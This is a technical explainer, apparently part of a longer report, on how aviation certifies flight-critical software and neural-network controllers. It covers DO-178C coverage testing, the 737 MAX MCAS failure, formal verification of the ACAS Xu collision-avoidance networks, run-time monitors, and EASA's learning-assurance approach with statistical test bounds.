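The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, made airliners dependent on flight-critical digital systems. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, the British regulator's head of avionics, admitted that his authority was "not able to establish to a fully verifiable level" that the A320's software was sound. The industry committee behind the software standard had already considered numerical limits for software errors, but decided against them because existing methods did not "yield results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted by Littlewood and Strigini). The FAA likewise acknowledges in its current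 guidance that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and it lets applicants use development assurance, which means planned checks throughout development.

For software, this usually means following DO-178C, the 2011 edition of the standard. The safety assessment first determines how bad the consequences of a software failure would be. The software is then assigned a level, from A if it could cause a catastrophe to E if it has no effect on safety. The developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Typical objectives are that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the code complies with them, and that the tests cover each one.

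Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that destroy lift after touchdown. Under DO-178C, the developer of their software writes a requirement for when they should extend and traces it to the code. Testers write their tests from the requirement rather than the code, so that a programmer's misunderstanding doesn't carry over into the tests. Other people review each step. At Level A, someone other than the author has to do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives. This person can work for the same company and sit at the next desk, so DO-178C requires much less independence than an outside sign-off would.

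Developers also follow restrictive coding rules. Goodloe mentions bans on recursion, in which a routine calls itself, and on requesting extra memory while the program runs. These bans keep the program's behaviour predictable enough to check.

### A small example of structural coverage

After running the tests, the developer measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. An unexercised line may point to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

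Suppose the spoilers should extend if the pilots have armed them and either the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning:

extend if armed AND (weight OR spinning)

Two tests are enough for Level B, one in which the spoilers extend and one in which they don't. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but MC/DC needs only four of them:

| Test | Armed | Weight | Spinning | Correct result |
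|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | extend |
| 2 | no | yes | no | stay in |
| 3 | yes | no | no | stay in |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate weight in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate spinning. According to the test-tool maker LDRA, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, so one with ten conditions may need only 11 tests instead of 1,024. However, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

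The four tests catch many mistakes. Test 1 fails if the programmer types AND instead of OR, and test 4 fails if the programmer forgets about the spinning wheels. But if the programmer leaves out the brackets, the line means (armed AND weight) OR spinning in most programming languages, and all four tests still pass with full MC/DC. This program would extend unarmed spoilers just after take-off, while the wheels are still turning. Replacing test 2 with "not armed, no weight, spinning" would reveal the mistake and still give full coverage. A tester who starts from the requirement that unarmed spoilers must never extend would probably include that test.

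### Why coverage tells little about a neural network

The code that runs the braking network is a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero. A handful of inputs exercises every statement and decision in it. Each decision has a single condition, so the same inputs give full MC/DC. If the developer replaced all 353 parameters with random numbers, those inputs would still cover practically all of the code. The network would fail its functional tests, but the developer could not detect the fault from coverage alone.

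In handwritten code, a programmer usually adds a branch to handle a particular case, so an unexercised branch may mean that a case is untested. The network's loop has no branches written for particular cases.

A stricter measure could count combinations of active and inactive units. Within each combination, the braking network computes one linear formula of distance, speed and grip. With only these three inputs, its 32 units can form fewer than half a million combinations, so testers could test every one that occurs. They still would not know whether each formula gives the right answer throughout its range. For a camera network with thousands of units, they could not even test every combination once. Aviation authorities have therefore begun to develop separate guidance for machine learning.

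### Does the process make software safer?

Littlewood and Strigini objected early to the standard's logic. In their paraphrase, aviation requires a very low failure probability but can't prove that the software achieves it, so it certifies the software by some other, insufficient method. In 2011 they wrote that there was still little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. No one was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, could not agree on what following its practices implied about a system's reliability.

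A developer's past successes give only limited confidence in its next product. Suppose a company has used the same method on *n* products and all of them proved reliable enough. For an observer who started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

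Defenders of the standard can point to its service record. Airliners have flown more than a billion hours since the previous edition, DO-178B, appeared in 1992, and investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal crash to code that departed from its requirements. This is strong evidence for the whole system, including experienced suppliers, cautious changes to proven designs, backup systems and trained pilots. It is much weaker evidence for any one practice, such as MC/DC, because no comparable fleet has flown without it. It is also little help in judging a new kind of software whose developers can't meet half the objectives.

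Others used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend DO-178B, saying that a standard is right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion hours if nobody can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini reject this use of their work because they never claimed that the same limit applies to every system. Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, takes a similar view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014). He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Because they can't do it in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

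Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Under guidelines for British nuclear plants cited by Littlewood and Strigini, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the plant needed. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 failure-free demands support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and testers can run that many.

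### Combining process and test evidence

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good practice, such as reviews, proofs and coverage, is evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate, because it aims to remove faults altogether. Researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference, which combines this probability with test results.

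An assessor who has seen the process evidence states a probability *θ* that the software contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If it does contain one, the assessor makes no claim about how often it will fail, and the method assumes the least favourable rate. The software then passes a test of *T* hours. Let *x* be the chance that faulty software would pass this test. The probability that the software fails in the next *T* hours is

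(1 − *θ*)(*x* − *x*²) / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*)

The numerator is the probability that the software is faulty, passes the test and then fails. The denominator is the probability that it passes the test, whether or not it is faulty.

If the fault causes frequent failures, *x* is close to 0 and the test would almost certainly have exposed it. If it causes very few, *x* is close to 1 and the software will probably survive the next *T* hours too. The chance of survival is lowest in between. For *θ* = 0.9, the minimum is 97.4%, at *x* = 0.487, compared with 50% for the observer who began with no knowledge. Over the next 10*T* hours, the chance is at least 93%, compared with 9%.

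The chance that the software never fails is at least 90%, however long the fleet flies. The one-in-a-billion target gives about the same chance for Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Assessors who can justify the 90% can therefore reach a comparable level of assurance without 3 billion hours of testing.

That is a big condition. The track-record formula would give 90% after eight successful products, but only if all eight were free of dangerous faults and the ninth resembles them. The method shows exactly how much depends on evidence about the process, but it doesn't supply that evidence. A single failure in the test also rules out perfection, which removes the benefit.

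No reasonable assessor would claim that a camera network is perfect, because everybody expects it to misread some images. With *θ* at zero, the method guarantees nothing. Variants start instead from confidence in a very low failure rate, but process evidence for such a rate is even harder to find. But a developer who has checked the small braking network against the formula on all 55 million rounded inputs could defend a high *θ*, at least for the claim that the network matches the formula.

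### What the process missed on the 737 MAX

The checks DO-178C requires are good at finding differences between code and requirements. They offer much less protection if the requirements themselves are wrong, as they were on the Boeing 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. False readings from a sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

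The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, so it would have passed tests against its requirements. Those requirements let MCAS rely on one sensor, although the aircraft had two, and let it push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing had also raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development.

The error began in the safety assessment. Boeing graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The FAA prohibits single points of failure only for catastrophic conditions, so this grade allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The grade depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator but did not reproduce the false sensor reading, which on the real flights also set off a stall warning and other alerts.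 A US House committee reported in 2020 that in an earlier simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic.

An outsider might have questioned the assumption, but much of the sign-off took place inside Boeing. US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf, and the agency had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans this way. The manufacturer pays these employees while they act for the regulator, whereas the boiler inspector described earlier works for a separate agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which the House committee published, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA reported perceiving undue pressure. According to the committee, some employees in this role knew about the slow simulator response and did not tell the FAA.

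Delegation is practical because the FAA has too few engineers to check every detail of an airliner, and the manufacturer's staff know the design best. It had also worked on aircraft with excellent safety records. But delegates can only pass on what they recognise as important, and the FAA's own engineers did not fully know how MCAS had changed.

Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle gets too high. In late 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification, and the FAA revised its guidance on system safety in 2024, partly in response. If a safety assessment relies on the crew, the manufacturer should now verify that pilots will notice the warning and can complete the necessary actions in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and may need to confirm their judgement in a simulator. The FAA still doesn't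 consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors, so a calculation that meets the one-in-a-billion target can depend on a crew response whose reliability nobody has quantified.

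## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a neural network controller

Researchers have repeatedly tried to prove properties of a set of small neural networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks are an early research version of ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the aviation standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu so that unmanned aircraft could share airspace with other traffic. The system advises a remote pilot. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) mentions demonstration flights on NASA's Ikhana aircraft.

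The designers described encounters between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. A computer then worked out the best advice for each situation, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. This produced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for much aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that approximate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

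The system takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

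ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time input. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 parameters. Engineers can compare its outputs with the table, an advantage that camera networks lack.

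### How a checker proves a property

A property combines a range for each input with a requirement on the output. For example, if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A program called a checker searches for a counterexample, an input within the ranges whose output breaks the requirement. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the ranges.

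The units make this difficult. Like those in the braking network, they are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative sum with zero. Each unit is either active (it outputs the sum) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the checker has fixed one of these cases for every unit, only one linear formula remains, and standard methods can determine whether it allows a counterexample.

Two units are enough to show this by hand. Suppose a braking network receives only the distance *d* in metres and brakes when its score is above zero:

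A = max(0, *d* − 15), B = max(0, *d* − 18), score = 2 − A + 2B

The property is that the network brakes at every distance from 0 to 21 metres. Tests at 15 and 21 metres both pass with a score of 2. The checker goes through the four combinations:

| Unit A | Unit B | Distances | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 to 15 | 2 | always brakes |
| active | inactive | 15 to 18 | 17 − *d* | fails from 17 |
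| inactive | active | none | – | impossible |
| active | active | 18 to 21 | *d* − 19 | fails up to 19 |

The network doesn't brake between 17 and 19 metres, so 18 metres is a counterexample. If the developer changes the constant in the score from 2 to 4, the scores become 4, 19 − *d* and *d* − 17. None of them falls below 1 over the distances where it applies, so the property holds for every distance up to 21 metres, including untested ones such as 17.34.

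The checker can often skip combinations. If the property covered only 19 to 21 metres, both units would always be active, so the checker would have nothing to split.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Each of the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network has two cases, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to prove properties of networks this large, about ten times the size earlier methods could handle. Its checker lets a unit's output temporarily differ from what its sum implies, repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Once the checker had split about 10% of the units, the ranges of possible values had often narrowed enough to settle which case applied to each of the others.

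They tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
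| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3 hours |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. One particular advisory in a given region | 1 each | all proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

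Katz and colleagues judged the 35 refutations of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be right, but a certifier should be wary when developers drop a requirement after the product has failed it. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, since the network's advice also differed from the table, and the team planned to retrain. Retraining invalidates earlier proofs, as it does earlier tests, though a computer can rerun the proofs.

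Checkers have become much faster. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports a proof of property 1 for every network, including the four that Reluplex could not finish. In the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

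### A correct network in an unsafe flight

Property 3 applies when the intruder is 460 to 550 metres ahead and both aircraft are flying faster than 1,050 km/h. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn at 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft only about 7 metres sideways in that time, but researchers count any pass within about 150 metres at the same height as a near mid-air collision. The network can therefore satisfy the property and still advise the turn much too late. Safety depends on the advice in the preceding minute and on how the aircraft responded to it.

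Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the aircraft's motion together over time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards in time. They started from every possible near collision and divided these into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 18.5 kilometres apart, where the system is inactive. They rounded the inputs to keep the number of network runs finite.

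Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the network: perfect sensors, an aircraft that responds instantly to commands, and an intruder that flies straight. Their search still found a collision, usually within a minute, and the collision also happened when they replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the network turned the aircraft back into it.

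A check of 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes, proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The original system allowed a collision at 1,058 km/h, just below that range.

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters in which the aircraft were climbing or descending relative to each other. These produced only about seven collisions, none with the aircraft flying faster than about 380 km/h. The main evidence for the system had been simulations comparing the number of collisions with and without it. A system can do well on that comparison and still cause some collisions itself. The backward search finds such cases but doesn't estimate how often they would occur in real traffic.

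### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A certificate, in this mathematical sense, is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system and removes the need to follow each trajectory. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give the conditions for a barrier certificate *B*. It must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. As the system moves, the closer *B* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. *B* therefore never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

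For a car that can brake at a constant rate *a*, a suitable function is

*B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

which is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. While the car brakes, *d* shrinks by *v* metres per second and *v*²/(2*a*) shrinks at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If the network always brakes when *B* is close to zero, the car can't hit the obstacle. The checker therefore has to examine the network's decision in each of those states, but not whole journeys.

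A Lyapunov certificate is a function that shows that a system settles at a target, such as a drone returning to a steady hover. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path, much as a ball loses height while rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

Developers now often train the certificate as a second neural network alongside the controller. When the checker finds a state that violates a condition, they add it to the training data and train again. The search for a certificate can fail even if the controller is safe, so a failed search does not prove that the controller is unsafe.

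### What current methods can handle

The number of state variables usually limits closed-loop proofs more than the size of the network does. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. In the 2026 competition, the certificate problems had two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six.

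In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) took under ten minutes to train a controller for a model of a four-rotor drone with ten state variables, together with a contraction certificate, which shows that nearby trajectories converge. Their method checks 2ⁿ extreme cases for *n* variables, which is 1,024 for the drone but more than a billion for a system with 30. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, avoid this growth with more efficient conditions, but only for machines whose own motion follows linear equations.

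Checkers can handle far larger networks if the property covers only a small region of inputs. For image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool in the competition settled 160 of 200 problems. Each problem was to determine whether slight changes to the pixels of one image could change the network's classification. Training with bounded sensitivity, discussed earlier for the braking network, can make such proofs easier.

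The checkers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to trust the checker when it reports that none exists. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is another source of error. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds every result, and acknowledged that their safeguards did not rule out a wrong verdict. A correct proof about exact numbers may still not hold for the network on board, because the aircraft's computer rounds too. Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. Developers can prove the property with a margin to guard against this. In the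 corrected two-unit example, the score never falls below 1, so tiny rounding errors can't stop the car from braking.

An error in the model of the aircraft is harder to guard against. In Bak and Tran's model, the aircraft turns at its full rate immediately, whereas a real one has to bank first. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, estimate the equations of motion from measurements and require the certificate to hold for every model that fits the data within the measurement error. They still have to list in advance the kinds of terms that the equations may contain. The proof does not cover the real aircraft if that list omits an effect, as the Lockheed Electra's designers overlooked propeller-driven flutter.

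### Run-time monitors

Engineers can also put an unproven network under a run-time monitor, as with the braking formula described earlier. In the Simplex design, the system switches to a verified backup controller when the monitor detects it approaching a limit. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes this approach for aircraft.

The developer then has to certify the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors they rely on at the assurance level the hazard requires. The network can have a lower level if none of its failures can prevent the backup from taking over. For example, a crash of the network's software must not stop the monitor, so the two need separate or well-protected computing resources.

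The developer also has to show that the backup can recover from every state in which it might take over. Unlike a car, which can usually brake, an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range and the slow aircraft still could not get clear, so a monitor that intervened at the last moment would not have helped.

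A barrier certificate can define when the backup takes over. Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach, which takes much less computation than checking all states in advance. If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the backup needs 5 seconds to recover, their conditions require the monitor to check 5.2 seconds ahead and finish each check within 0.1 seconds.

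For ACAS Xu, the lookup table can serve as a partial backup. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid in which a checker compares the network with the table, region by region, and the aircraft carries table entries to correct disagreements. In an earlier study of this design, the network agreed with the table 95.4% of the time, and the extra entries took up 162 kilobytes, compared with about 122 megabytes for the network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) removes the network and compresses the table exactly, in a form that engineers can check with ordinary logic. If the compressed table fits on the aircraft's computer, there is little reason to certify a network that approximates it.

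A monitor can't detect an error in its own measurements. A monitor for MCAS on the 737 MAX that read the same faulty sensor would have received the same false angle. A monitor also can't protect against hazards for which nobody set a limit, or detect poor decisions that stay within the limits. Stricter limits catch more problems, but they also make the backup take over more often, so the operator loses much of the network's benefit.

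### Properties that nobody can write down

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a condition such as "the intruder is within 500 metres" refers to a single number. There is no comparable way to define "a pedestrian is present" in terms of pixels, which is the problem Goodloe raised with his hummingbird example. The image proofs in the competition avoid this problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. They can show that slight changes to that image don't alter the network's output, but they don't cover the same pedestrian seen from another angle or wearing a different coat.

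One way around this is to generate the images from quantities that engineers can measure. In another set of competition problems, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The checker treats the pair as a single network with five inputs, and the property is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and refuting it in 12. The proofs cover only images that the first network can generate, so they don't apply to a vehicle with an unusual load if the network can't generate an image of one.

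In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose specifying what the perception system reports, such as objects, positions and uncertainties. A contract states when the reports should be reliable and how accurate they should be. For the braking car, it might require that in daylight the camera network never overestimates the distance to a pedestrian by more than 10%. The braking function can then divide each reported distance by 1.1, and a checker can prove that the car brakes in time whenever the contract holds.

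The developer has to test whether the contract holds, so the 3/*n* rule limits how low a failure rate they can claim. A limit on the distance error also doesn't help if the network fails to report the pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between sensor data and concepts such as "pedestrian" is often incomplete in open environments, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. They want the perception system to report "unknown" when it can't meet its contract, so that the car can slow down. But a network that confidently misses a pedestrian wouldn't report "unknown".

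## Neural networks in aircraft: the European and American approaches

Aircraft makers also want networks that find a runway in a camera image or spot an obstacle on a taxiway. Formal proofs like those for ACAS Xu cover little of what such a network must do, so regulators need other evidence. European and American regulators agree on most of the technical problems but disagree about where to start.

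### Standards first or applications first

EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves the first products. It published a roadmap for AI in 2020 and its first guidance for applicants in 2021. The FAA began formal work around 2022. It takes one application at a time, agrees with the applicant on the evidence, and leaves broader standards for later. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which need approval in both Europe and the United States.

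The FAA and EASA disagree most clearly over ED-324/ARP6983, a draft standard for machine learning in aviation. The FAA objects that the draft stresses how developers work more than how the deployed model performs. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argued that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The carmakers Volkswagen and FCA had a similar disagreement over NHTSA's false-braking tests.

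Neither regulator considers the existing software rules sufficient. The FAA rules out relying on "traditional aviation design assurance" for machine-learning systems on its *Technical Discipline* page about them. *AFE 87 Final Report* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) documents an industry project, led by a Collins engineer, that had reached much the same conclusion. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the FAA has also studied the European method with the Swiss company Daedalean, whose network finds runways for the pilots of small aircraft.

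### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls its method learning assurance. It developed the method in two earlier projects with Daedalean and set it out in a 2024 concept paper. The developer plans and records checks meant to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model performs as required on inputs it has not seen before.

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each system and then to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned part, making a W. The first half of the W runs down from requirements to data and training, then up to a verified model. The second half runs down to the aircraft's hardware and software, then up to tests of the complete system.

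Consider a hypothetical network that marks the runway in images from a nose camera, so that pilots can check their position during an approach.

The developer first defines the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the runway network, this includes the software that resizes each image and converts the marked outline into a position. Assessors treat it all as one unit because a resizing error can make the output wrong even if the network has no faults. The developer then writes requirements for the unit. For example, it must detect the runway in at least 98% of images taken by day, from 5 kilometres out to touchdown, on paved runways with standard markings.

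In data management, the developer has to set criteria for the data and verify that the data meet them. The criteria include completeness, which means that the data cover every part of the operational design domain, and representativeness, which means that conditions appear in the data about as often as in service. With five distance bands, four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and six runway types, the runway network has 360 combinations. A set of 10,000 images has about 28 per combination on average, but real recordings cluster around good weather and busy airports. Adding images of rare conditions makes the set more complete but less representative, so the developer then has to weight the results to estimate performance in service.

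People usually draw the correct outlines, called labels, by hand. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to fail on 1% of the images. Consistent mistakes are worse. If the labellers always include the paved shoulder beside the runway, the network will learn to include it too, and a test with the same kind of labels will count the error as correct. A second team could discover the problem by labelling a sample independently.

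The developer divides the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for the final measurement. A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 during the last minute of a landing, many of them nearly identical. If the images were split at random, most test images would have a near-copy in the training set, so the network could score well by memorizing the training images. Keeping all images from one airport in the same set avoids this.

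The developer records the training settings and the version of each dataset so that an auditor can trace how a model was produced. The model is trained on the ground and does not learn in flight. EASA asks the developer to identify the training software, but requires its formal qualification only if the developer wants credit for it in certification. It prefers that developers rely on this software as little as possible and concentrate on the resulting fixed model.

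To verify the trained model, the developer measures its performance on the independent test set and calculates a limit on how much worse it could perform in service, which EASA calls a generalisation bound. The developer also adds noise, blur or small shifts to the images to check that the output remains stable.

The aircraft's computer is usually smaller than the one used for training, so developers often compress the model, for example by storing each parameter as one of 256 values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding shifts each parameter by up to 0.004. A network that only just recognised a hazy runway before compression may miss it afterwards. EASA requires evidence that such conversions do not degrade the model's behaviour. Developers can obtain it by running the same test images through both versions and examining every difference.

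Ordinary software tests would not reveal the degradation, because they check whether the code implements its design, and the rounded parameters are part of that design. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the draft joint standard therefore requires the comparison on the integrated system. If the developer later changes the processor, an impact analysis has to determine which checks to repeat.

EASA also requires the system to record data in service and to give its users enough explanation to judge its output. For instance, a pilot might see the outline drawn over the camera image and notice that it follows a taxiway.

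### What a held-out test set guarantees

Suppose the runway network misses the runway in 50 of 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.5%. The rate in service could be higher because the test set happened to contain easy images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how much luck can distort the result. If the *n* test images are independent draws from the conditions the network will meet in service, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by *ε* or more is at most

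e^(−2*nε*²)

For 95% confidence, this probability must be 5%, which gives

*ε* = √(ln 20/(2*n*)) = √(3.00/20,000) ≈ 0.0122

The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the network misses the runway in at most 0.5% + 1.22% = 1.72% of images, which is below the 2% limit. Halving the allowance of 1.22 percentage points would take four times as many images.

The inequality requires no assumption about how the network works, and it also applies to measurements such as average position error, as long as the error has a known maximum. For counts of hits and misses, it gives a higher upper limit than necessary. An exact calculation for 50 misses in 10,000 gives an upper limit of 0.63%. If the network made no errors, Hoeffding's inequality would still give a limit of 1.22%, compared with 0.03% from the 3/*n* rule. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 with no observed errors takes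 about 150 million images with the inequality and 30,000 with the 3/*n* rule.

The calculation also shows why the test set has to stay hidden from the developer. If the developer tries 100 versions of the network on it and keeps the best, any of the 100 could have scored well by chance, so the formula has to use ln 2,000 instead of ln 20. The allowance rises to 1.95 percentage points, and a network with a measured rate of 0.5% no longer meets the 2% limit.

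Measuring on the training data is far worse, because training in effect picks the best of all possible networks. Even the small braking network, with 353 parameters stored in 32 bits each, is one of about 2^11,296 possible networks. With 10,000 training examples, the same reasoning gives an allowance of 63 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but using a separate test set is much simpler.

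The guarantee fails if conditions in service differ from those in the test. Suppose 9,800 of the test images were clear and 200 hazy, and the network missed the runway in 20 of the clear images (0.2%) and 30 of the hazy ones (15%). If an airline then uses the network at an airport where half the approaches are hazy, the expected error rate is about 7.6%, more than four times the guaranteed maximum, although the network and the calculation are unchanged. The airline could have seen this risk from a separate bound for haze, but with only 200 hazy images, that bound allows an error rate of up to 24%.

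Conditions missing from the test set are harder to deal with. If they make up 5% of approaches, the developer has to assume that the network could fail on all of them. The overall limit is then 0.95 × 1.72% + 5%, or 6.6%. Someone also has to justify the 5% figure, and no test on the existing images can do that.

The images also have to be independent. If the 10,000 test images come from only 100 landings, a patch of glare may spoil a hundred images in a row. In the worst case, the set is equivalent to only 100 independent samples, and the allowance grows to 12 percentage points. Justifying a bound therefore requires evidence about where the data came from.

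### Europe's proposed rules

EASA began turning its guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It is the first step of the rulemaking, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

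The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 of EASA's levels of AI, but not Level 3. These levels describe how people and the system share the work, and are separate from assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, AI assists a person, for example by marking a runway. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts while a person supervises. At Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention.

Public comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, still to come at that point, will adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA can impose requirements from its concept papers on individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described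 AI assistance for pilots as something the industry was exploring.

The guidance has moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third version of its concept paper for comment. This version covers Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. Comments closed on 12 August.

### The joint standard

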